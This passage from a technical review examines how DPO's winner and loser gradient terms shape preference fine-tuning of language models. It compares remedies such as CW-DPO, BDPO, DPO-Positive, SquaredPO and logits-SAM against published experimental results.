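Yan and colleagues attribute the on-policy advantage to the loser's slower decline. The best case does have the slowest decline, but the other cases do not follow the pattern. The loser fell second slowest in the worst case at both 13B and 33B, and fastest in the second-best case at 13B. Apart from chance variation between runs, changing the source of the responses caused the differences in score. But it also changed the responses' quality, style and length, so the experiment does not show that the loser term was responsible.

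### Removing one term at a time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. Before removing the terms, they measured what each one contributed to the final model. They took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and, at earlier checkpoints, computed the inner product between the gradient of the fine-tuning loss on those answers and the gradient of each term. A positive inner product means that a step on the term makes the final answers more likely.

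On UltraFeedback prompts, the winner term supplied nearly all of the movement towards the final answers. On HH-RLHF prompts, the winner term moved the policy towards the final answers early in training, while the loser term moved it away. The two terms later switched directions, between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen. The same switch appeared in a single run of online DPO, which samples new pairs from the policy before each update.

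The scores closely matched the actual effect of one plain gradient step, but training used an Adam-type optimiser. They are also correlational, and they use the final model's answers as the target whether or not those answers are good.

Wang and colleagues also tested how removing one term affects response quality. In one arm, they trained from the start on the winner term alone, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In the other, they took a standard DPO checkpoint, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, and continued on the loser term alone. In both model families, both removals gave a lower AlpacaEval win rate against the fine-tuned starting model than standard DPO did, even though each removed a term in the phase when its score was negative.

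This is direct causal evidence that the loser term is useful early in training. By Ren's account, the term should do the least harm at that stage, while Wang and colleagues' own scores indicate that it pushes the model in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues interpret its early role as regularisation, meaning that it keeps the winner term from overfitting. The experiment is stronger evidence that the loser term is useful than that it works as regularisation. GPT-5.5 judged the answers with no correction for length, so some of the difference could come from longer answers.

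The design omits the most important test for late instability, removing the loser term late in training while keeping the winner term. The results also cover only win rates, not how each removal changed the winner's probability or the entropy.

The schedule that Wang and colleagues propose for Qwen beat standard DPO, even though its phases are nearly the same as those in the removal study. It uses only the winner term until step 100 and only the loser term from step 200, each at double strength, with a gradual transition in between. Perhaps removing a term early does harm that later training repairs, or perhaps the gradual transition matters. The removal study shows that each term was helping a standard run when it was removed, but not that every good run needs both terms throughout.

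### Changing the quality of winners and losers

A different way to separate the two sides is to vary the data. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project, ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model, and changed one side of the pair while holding the other fixed. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

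| Quality of the response that varies | Worst response as the loser, winner varies | Best response as the winner, loser varies |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Improving the winner added 10.7 points, while changing the loser moved the score by at most 2.9. In a second test with identical winners, swapping the losers to widen the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Because Pan and colleagues controlled the data, these results show the causal effect of response quality. The paper overstates the pattern when it says that every benchmark score rises with the winner's quality, since the mathematics and instruction-following scores both fell when that quality went from low to medium.

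It would be a mistake to conclude that the loser term does little. Its gradient depends on which tokens the loser contains and how likely they are, and a reward model's score measures neither. Pan and colleagues do identify one case in which the term nearly vanishes on average. If the losers are fresh samples from the policy, with no selection for low quality, the average gradient of their log-probability is

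Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

If the pair weight were constant, the loser term would then add only noise. But the weight is slightly larger for losers that have gained probability since training began, so to first order the loser term also pulls the model gently back towards the reference model. The result is supervised fine-tuning on the winners plus a weak Kullback–Leibler penalty. This argument does not apply to the on-policy pairs of Yan and colleagues, because GPT-4 picked the worst of eight samples as the loser.

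Pan and colleagues confirmed the prediction by comparing such a run with plain fine-tuning on the same winners. The table adds their ordinary DPO run, which also used those winners but took the worst response as the loser:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
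| DPO, losers sampled from the policy | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst response as the loser | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval, training on the winners accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and truthfulness, DPO with clearly bad losers scored 3 to 5 points higher than fine-tuning, and 0.8 to 2.4 points higher on the smaller Open Assistant dataset. These comparisons are less reliable than those among DPO runs because fine-tuning and DPO can need different learning rates.

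The source of the losers also mattered. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10 per cent on-policy data, with rejected responses from the model itself, the AlpacaEval score with high-quality winners rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than any change in loser quality had produced, but truthfulness fell by 1.9. With low-quality winners, the same mixture raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.9 points.

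## Choosing a change to the loss or the data, and judging it

DPO multiplies the winner and loser terms by the same pair weight. Most published remedies replace this weight with two different numbers, a winner coefficient that multiplies the gradient of log π_θ(y_w) and a loser coefficient that multiplies the gradient of log π_θ(y_l). A larger coefficient makes the winner rise faster or the loser fall faster, respectively. The last column of the table gives both coefficients, winner first, for the earlier worked example (β = 0.1, Δ_w = −3, Δ_l = −13).

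| Change | Winner coefficient | Loser coefficient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | β(1 − a) | β(1 − a) | 0.027, 0.027 |
| Loser scaled by w = 0.5 | β(1 − a) | wβ(1 − a) | 0.041, 0.021 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | β(1 − a) | β(1 − a) λexp(Δ_l) / (λexp(Δ_l) + 1 − λ) | 0.056, 10^−7 |
| Added likelihood loss, α = 1 | β(1 − a) + α | β(1 − a) | 1.027, 0.027 |
| DPO-Positive, κ = 5, while Δ_w < 0 | (1 + κ)β(1 − a) | β(1 − a) | 0.373, 0.062 |
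| SquaredPO | β(1 − a)(1 − Δ_w)exp(−Δ_w) | β(1 − a)(1 − Δ_l)exp(−Δ_l) | 0, 0 |
| IPO | 2(1/(2β) − D) | 2(1/(2β) − D) | −10, −10 |

In each row, a is computed from that loss's own margin, so coefficients with the same formula can have different values. The ratio of the two coefficients matters more than their size, because Adam cancels much of any common factor. The table omits changes to the reference model because they alter only a.

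### Scaling the loser term

The method of Zhang and colleagues, CW-DPO, multiplies Δ_l by a cooling weight

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ)

where ℓ is the loser's average log-probability per token. At the default settings, ℓ_floor = −3 and τ = 1, the weight is 0.5 for a loser whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.05, and it falls to 0.05 at a typical probability of about 0.003. The loser in the worked example averages −1.36 nats per token and keeps a weight of 0.84. The cooling weight depends on the loser's current probability, so unlike the pair weight it is already small at the first step for a loser that the reference model also finds improbable.

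The weight sits inside the sigmoid, in L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − wΔ_l)), so it also weakens the brake. Take a pair late in training, with β = 0.1, Δ_w = 2 and Δ_l = −30:

| Weight | Margin | 1 − a | Winner coefficient | Loser coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 3.2 | 0.039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.154 | 0.0154 | 0.0077 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.0310 | 0.0062 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.413 | 0.0413 | 0.0021 |
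| 0.05, outside the sigmoid | 3.2 | 0.039 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |

A cooling weight of 0.05 raises the winner coefficient more than tenfold and only halves the loser's. For this pair, any weight between about 0.1 and 1 makes the loser coefficient larger than in DPO, by up to a factor of two. The method therefore works mainly by strengthening the winner term. Multiplying the loser's detached loss by w, as in the last row, weakens only the loser term.

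Zhang and colleagues treat w as a constant when they derive their gradient, but they do not mention detaching it in their algorithm. If a program differentiates through w, the loser coefficient is multiplied by 1 + (1 − w)Δ_l/(τ|y_l|), where |y_l| is the loser's length. With w = 0.05 and Δ_l = −30, this factor is 0.86 for a 200-token loser and −1.85 for a ten-token caption. The negative factor means that training would raise the caption's probability, even though it is the loser.

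*Gradient-Gated DPO* detaches its weight, called a gate, and makes it switch more sharply. One version computes the gate from the geometric mean of the loser's token probabilities, and the gate is 0.5 when that mean is 0.10. The other uses the tenth percentile of those probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005. At the default settings, the first gate can fall to 0.007, but the second never falls below 0.44. Neither gate responds to a single very improbable token. For example, the earlier loser with 99 tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.001 has a gate of almost 1 and a cooling weight of 0.95.

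Other methods use the same ratio for every pair. Flex-DPO uses separate values β_w and β_l, which give the coefficients β_w(1 − a) and β_l(1 − a). DPO-Shift multiplies Δ_l by the same factor for all pairs.

The first-order conditions for gradient entanglement show how small the factor should be. If g_w·g_l is positive, a step raises the winner and lowers the loser only when

g_w·g_l / |g_l|² < w < |g_w|² / g_w·g_l

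For a winner gradient of length 1, a loser gradient of length 3 and a cosine of 0.5, w must lie between 0.17 and 0.67 for the winner to rise and the loser to fall. At 0.05, both responses rise and the loser rises faster, so the gap shrinks. For the nearly parallel gradients in the measurement example (lengths 1 and 1.1, inner product 1.025), the range is only 0.85 to 0.98. A gate of 0.44 would suit the first pair, but on the second it would make the loser rise almost as fast as the winner. In the experiments, LLaMA-7B's losers gained 2.17 nats with the token-level gate after extended fine-tuning, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes this to the same inner product.

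That paper's most detailed results are for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The figures are changes in nats from the fine-tuned model:

| Method | Gap | Winner | Loser | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | +11.1 | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
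| Gate, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

(The paper prints a gap of 8.9 for the second row, which does not match its own figures for winner and loser.)

The fairest comparison is between IPO and the first gate, because both end at a gap of 8.5 nats. The gated model's winners are about 2 nats higher than IPO's, and its unrelated responses are about 6 nats higher. DPO ends at a much larger gap, so part of its damage may come from training further. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss with a target gap of 1/(2β), and it gives the winner and loser terms equal coefficients. IPO still achieves over four fifths of gating's reduction in the winner's decline, so most of that improvement doesn't require a different ratio between the terms.

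Gating raised the winners' log-probability for all four models on both datasets. Two language models judged the answers to 30 prompts, and the gated versions won 52.0 to 68.7 per cent of the time in each of 32 comparisons. With 30 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 9 percentage points. The 32 comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they are far from independent.

### Where the captioning gain comes from

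Zhang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model to caption images from the COCO dataset. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, CW-DPO scored 142.6 and DPO 137.2. The abstract calls the cooling weight the "primary driver" of the gains, but the ablations give most of the credit to the first training stage:

| First stage | Second stage | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
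| Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | 137.2 |
| None | DPO with cooling weight | 137.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO with cooling weight | 138.9 |
| Smoothed fine-tuning | None | 140.7 |
| Smoothed fine-tuning | DPO with fixed weight | 141.5 |
| Smoothed fine-tuning | DPO with cooling weight | 142.6 |

The smoothed first stage alone accounts for 3.5 of the 5.4 points, and using an adaptive weight instead of a fixed one adds 1.1. The paper averages scores over five runs but doesn't report their spread, so the 1.1 points may be within ordinary variation between runs. It gives 0.7 and 1.0 as examples of the fixed weight without specifying which produced the score of 141.5. If the weight was 1.0, that score comes from plain DPO after a better first stage.

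The paper is also inconsistent about the DPO baseline, which starts from smoothed fine-tuning in one passage but from ordinary fine-tuning in a table. If the passage were right, DPO would have lost 3.5 points from its starting score, and the cooling weight would deserve more credit. But a fixed weight also avoided that loss, so the table is more likely to be right.

One ablation does support the concern about easy losers. When Zhang and colleagues stopped filtering out extremely improbable losers, CIDEr fell to 137.4, the largest drop in any of the ablations. It is unclear what they removed, because the method as described has no filter apart from the cooling weight. If they removed a separate filter, discarding such losers matters more than weighting them.

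The first stage itself contains a loser term. Its printed loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning the penalty

0.1 × max(0, C + log π_θ(y_l))

averaged over the batch. Zhang and colleagues say that this keeps the losers from becoming too improbable, but the formula does the opposite. It pushes losers down until their average log-probability reaches −C, then stops. The winner coefficient is 1 throughout, while the loser coefficient is 0.1 and then 0. If the program matches the formula, most of the captioning gain comes from a stage that combines a strong winner term with a weak loser term that has a definite stopping point.

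### Bounding the loser term

BDPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability of the loser with a mixture, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. The margin becomes

m = β[Δ_w − log(λexp(Δ_l) + 1 − λ)]

However far the loser's probability falls, the loser can add at most −log(1 − λ) to the gap, which is 0.69 nats at λ = 0.5. Cho and colleagues justify this bound by the divergent derivative with respect to π_l discussed earlier. In terms of log-probability, the mixture shrinks the loser term towards zero as the loser falls. At λ = 0.5, the loser's coefficient starts at half the winner's, drops to 5 per cent of the winner's after the loser has fallen by 3 nats, and is under 1 per cent after 5 nats. Over 200 tokens, 5 nats is only 0.025 per token. From then on, BDPO is practically fine-tuning on the winners with a slowly shrinking weight.

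Cho and colleagues also prove that, with a single pair in the dataset, the winner's probability cannot fall below (1 − λ) times its reference value as long as the loss never rises above its starting value. The margin starts at zero, so under this condition it never becomes negative. Δ_w is therefore at least log(λexp(Δ_l) + 1 − λ), which is greater than log(1 − λ). With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee does not cover every winner.

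To compare the methods in an extreme run, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the winners' log-probability, while the other three methods raised it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model was 372 for DPO, 347 with an added likelihood loss, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for BDPO. Their benchmark results come from shorter runs on full datasets:

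| Benchmark and model | DPO | DPO-Positive | Added likelihood loss | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5B | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, 7B | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

BDPO is ahead in every row, and it also beat DPO at every λ tested on the 0.5B model. But each configuration was run only once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, which gives each score a sampling error of nearly 2 points. BDPO leads DPO on IFEval by only 1.9 and 1.6 points.

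### Strengthening the winner term

An added likelihood loss, −α log π_θ(y_w), raises the winner coefficient by α and leaves the loser coefficient unchanged. With the common settings α = 1 and β = 0.1, the winner coefficient starts at 21 times the loser's. The ratio then grows as the pair weight shrinks, because α stays fixed and the winner coefficient never falls below it. Cho and colleagues warn that this pulls the policy away from the reference model, and in their 100-epoch run the winners' probability approached 100 per cent.

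A much smaller α may be enough. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the winner's probability rises if its coefficient is more than 1.5 times the loser's. At the start of training, that requires an α of only 0.025. Cho and colleagues conclude from contour plots that values of 0.01 and 0.1 fail to correct DPO, but those plots show where the loss is low and don't show whether a step raises or lowers the winner's probability in a model with shared weights.

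A model can lose other abilities even when the likelihood of the winning responses holds steady. Ye Yuan's runs on financial filings all included a likelihood loss. For responses of equal length, this made the winner coefficient three times the loser's at the start and about 1,100 times at the final margin of 7. The winners' likelihood stayed level, but the model lost 30 points on routing queries, 8.6 of them by step 20 of 180. Yuan had no run without the likelihood loss, so it may have prevented worse damage.

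**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the winner falls below its reference probability. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

m = β(Δ_w − Δ_l − κ max(0, −Δ_w))

With κ = 5, the winner coefficient is six times the loser's while the penalty is active. The penalty is inside the sigmoid, so it also increases the loser coefficient, from 0.027 to 0.062 in the worked example.

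Cho and colleagues object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the winner's probability is close to zero. This fairly describes their plot, where the winner is a single answer with a reference probability of 0.4. But for a long response, a fall of 3 nats is small per token, yet it reduces the margin by 1.5. In their toy task, DPO-Positive kept the winner's probability level but did not raise it. The formula makes this likely, because the extra push disappears once the winner returns to its reference level.

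### Holding each response near its reference probability

DPO constrains only the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l. Cal-DPO gives each response its own target by adding the penalties (Δ_w − c)² and (Δ_l + c)², with c = 1/(2β). The winner coefficient becomes β(1 − a) + 2(c − Δ_w), and the loser coefficient becomes β(1 − a) + 2(c + Δ_l). At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5 nats, and at the start of training the penalty term in each coefficient is 200 times as large as the DPO term. Cal-DPO is therefore close to a regression on two fixed targets, which may be why it kept the winners' likelihood from falling without a gate.

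Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, derive a different loss by replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty in the RLHF objective. Their SquaredPO has the margin

m = β(Δ_w exp(−Δ_w) − Δ_l exp(−Δ_l))

They describe the method as DPO with a β that grows as a response becomes less likely. Differentiating gives each response the extra factor (1 − Δ)exp(−Δ), which is 1 at the start and 80 when Δ = −3. The gradient therefore pushes a winner that has fallen strongly back up. It pushes a loser that has fallen down just as strongly, but the margin saturates soon afterwards. At β = 0.01, which they use in their experiments, 1 − a drops to 0.05 once the loser has fallen by 4.2 nats with the winner unmoved, whereas DPO needs a gap of 294 nats to reach the same value.

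The factor changes sign at Δ = 1. Once a winner has gained more than 1 nat, it is past the maximum and further training pushes it back down, while training pushes a loser with the same gain further up. For a response of 200 tokens, 1 nat is a very small change.

The theoretical argument for SquaredPO uses an objective that penalises only responses in the dataset and leads to the same loss. For DPO, under mild assumptions, the optimal solutions of that objective give every response in the data at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. For SquaredPO, the limit is 100 per cent. Pipano and colleagues prove that a limit of at least 100 per cent is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The argument also applies only to optimal solutions, not to the path that gradient descent takes.

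When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, 99.63 per cent of the winners whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21 per cent did. With Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57 per cent for DPO and 1.64 per cent for SquaredPO. The near-total persistence in the Llama run may be partly due to the low β of 0.01, at which DPO's gradient shrinks only slowly as the margin between winner and loser grows.

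GPT-4 also compared the trained Llama models' summaries with the starting model's:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but never beat the starting model by more than a point, as one would expect from a loss that stops widening the gap after a few nats. The comparison did not include DPO with a larger β as a control. At β = 0.7, DPO would reach the same 1 − a of 0.05 at a gap of 4.2 nats. Stopping DPO after one epoch also avoided the collapse, and that model scored 29.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 29.2 for SquaredPO.

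### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This nearly doubles the computation per step, so *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* proposes logits-SAM, which limits the initial move to the output layer and adds almost no computation.

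Logits-SAM changes the residuals and leaves both coefficients unchanged. It evaluates the residuals after a step that increases the DPO loss. That step makes the loser more likely and the winner less likely, so the loser's residual is shorter than at the original weights and the winner's is longer. In the curvature analysis, an ordinary loser step multiplies the residual's component along an eigenvector by 1 + sλ, where λ is now the eigenvalue. With logits-SAM the factor is 1 + sλ(1 − rλ), where r measures the size of the shift. For the peaked four-token example, with eigenvalues of 0.155, 0.022 and 0.006, r = 1 slows the growth by about 16, 2 and 0.6 per cent, so the correction acts mainly on the direction that squeezes probability into the top token.

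The paper's theory covers one term at a time, but its predictions also held in full DPO runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. SAM raised the winners' log-probability, slowed the losers' decline and kept the most likely responses from gaining probability. No change to the coefficients can explain these effects.

### Changing the losers

Sampling losers from the policy leaves the coefficients alone and shortens the losers' residuals. The mathematics experiments described earlier did not isolate this effect.

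Zhang and colleagues tested on-policy losers in captioning, and both DPO and CW-DPO got worse. They replaced losers written by GPT-4 with captions from their own fine-tuned model, generated by beam search, which looks for the most likely outputs. DPO's CIDEr score fell from 137.2 to 135.5, below the 136.8 of its fine-tuned starting model, and CW-DPO's fell from 142.6 to 140.8.

They attribute the drop to a higher proportion of easy losers. That is hard to reconcile with beam search, which by design produces outputs with a high average log-probability. Label noise is a more likely cause, because they picked one of five candidates at random as the loser and checked only that it differed from the human caption, not that it was worse. The experiment is also further evidence that the cooling weight is not the main source of the gain. The weight should be close to 1 for beam-search losers, yet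 CW-DPO still led DPO by 5.3 points, almost the same as before.

### Twenty variants against plain DPO

The papers above mostly test their own methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Li compared 20 losses, including plain DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.76 per cent on GSM8K. The results for some of the others were:

| Variant | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
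|---|---|---|
| ORPO (no reference model) | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| ODPO | −1.39 | 0.453 |

With 19 comparisons, some p-values are likely to fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0026, and no variant outperformed DPO at that threshold.

This does not show that the variants are equivalent to DPO. The standard deviation of DPO's scores across seeds was 2.27 points, so a typical variant would have needed a lead of about 5 or 6 points to pass. Leads of about 4 points for ORPO and DPO-Positive remain plausible but unproven. Detecting a true difference of 2 points between two methods chosen in advance, with a similar spread, would take around 16 runs of each. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final loss was exactly the same for all five seeds,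 so changing the seed may have changed little about their training.

The study describes the training of three variants as pathological, including Cal-DPO, whose final loss was between 10 and 45. But a loss value is comparable only with other values of the same loss, and at β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's two penalties add 50 to the loss before training begins, so values in that range could be normal progress.

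DPO-Positive has the most consistent support from separate groups on small models. It beat DPO on GSM8K in Li's comparison and on both benchmarks in Cho and colleagues' tests of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, it was slightly behind DPO. Li reports that the ranking of post-training methods changes with model size, so a result on a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

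### An order for trying changes

Changes that take little effort and leave DPO's loss intact are a sensible place to start, because they also provide the baseline for judging other changes. Every comparison should use several seeds and match the models on log-ratio gap, since a method that trains less will otherwise look more stable.

| Order | Change | Result that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
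| 1 | Tune β, the learning rate and the stopping point | Held-out scores no longer peak and then fall |
| 2 | Remove mislabelled pairs and extremely unlikely losers, or sample losers from the policy and have a judge confirm that they are worse | Top-token log-probability rises less and unrelated probes fall less |
| 3 | Add a small likelihood loss, or use DPO-Positive | Δ_w stays near or above zero on held-out pairs, and correct answers on other tasks keep their log-probability |
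| 4 | Scale the loser by a fixed factor, outside the sigmoid | The winner rises while the loser still falls |
| 5 | Make the factor adaptive, with a gate or cooling weight | It beats the best fixed factor |
| 6 | Bound the movement, with BDPO or SquaredPO | It beats DPO with a larger β or an earlier stop |

Logits-SAM can be added at any point because it does not change the coefficients. It is working if the top tokens gain less probability at the same gap.

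The measurements described earlier can narrow the choice. If g_w·g_l is below |g_w|² for most pairs but the winners' probabilities still fall, the pairs' own losers are not the main cause, and steps 4 and 5 are unlikely to help much. If g_w·g_l is above |g_w|², the range for w given earlier shows how far to scale down the loser term. When that range differs widely between pairs, an adaptive factor has an advantage over a fixed one, but it should depend on the two gradients and not only on the loser's probability.
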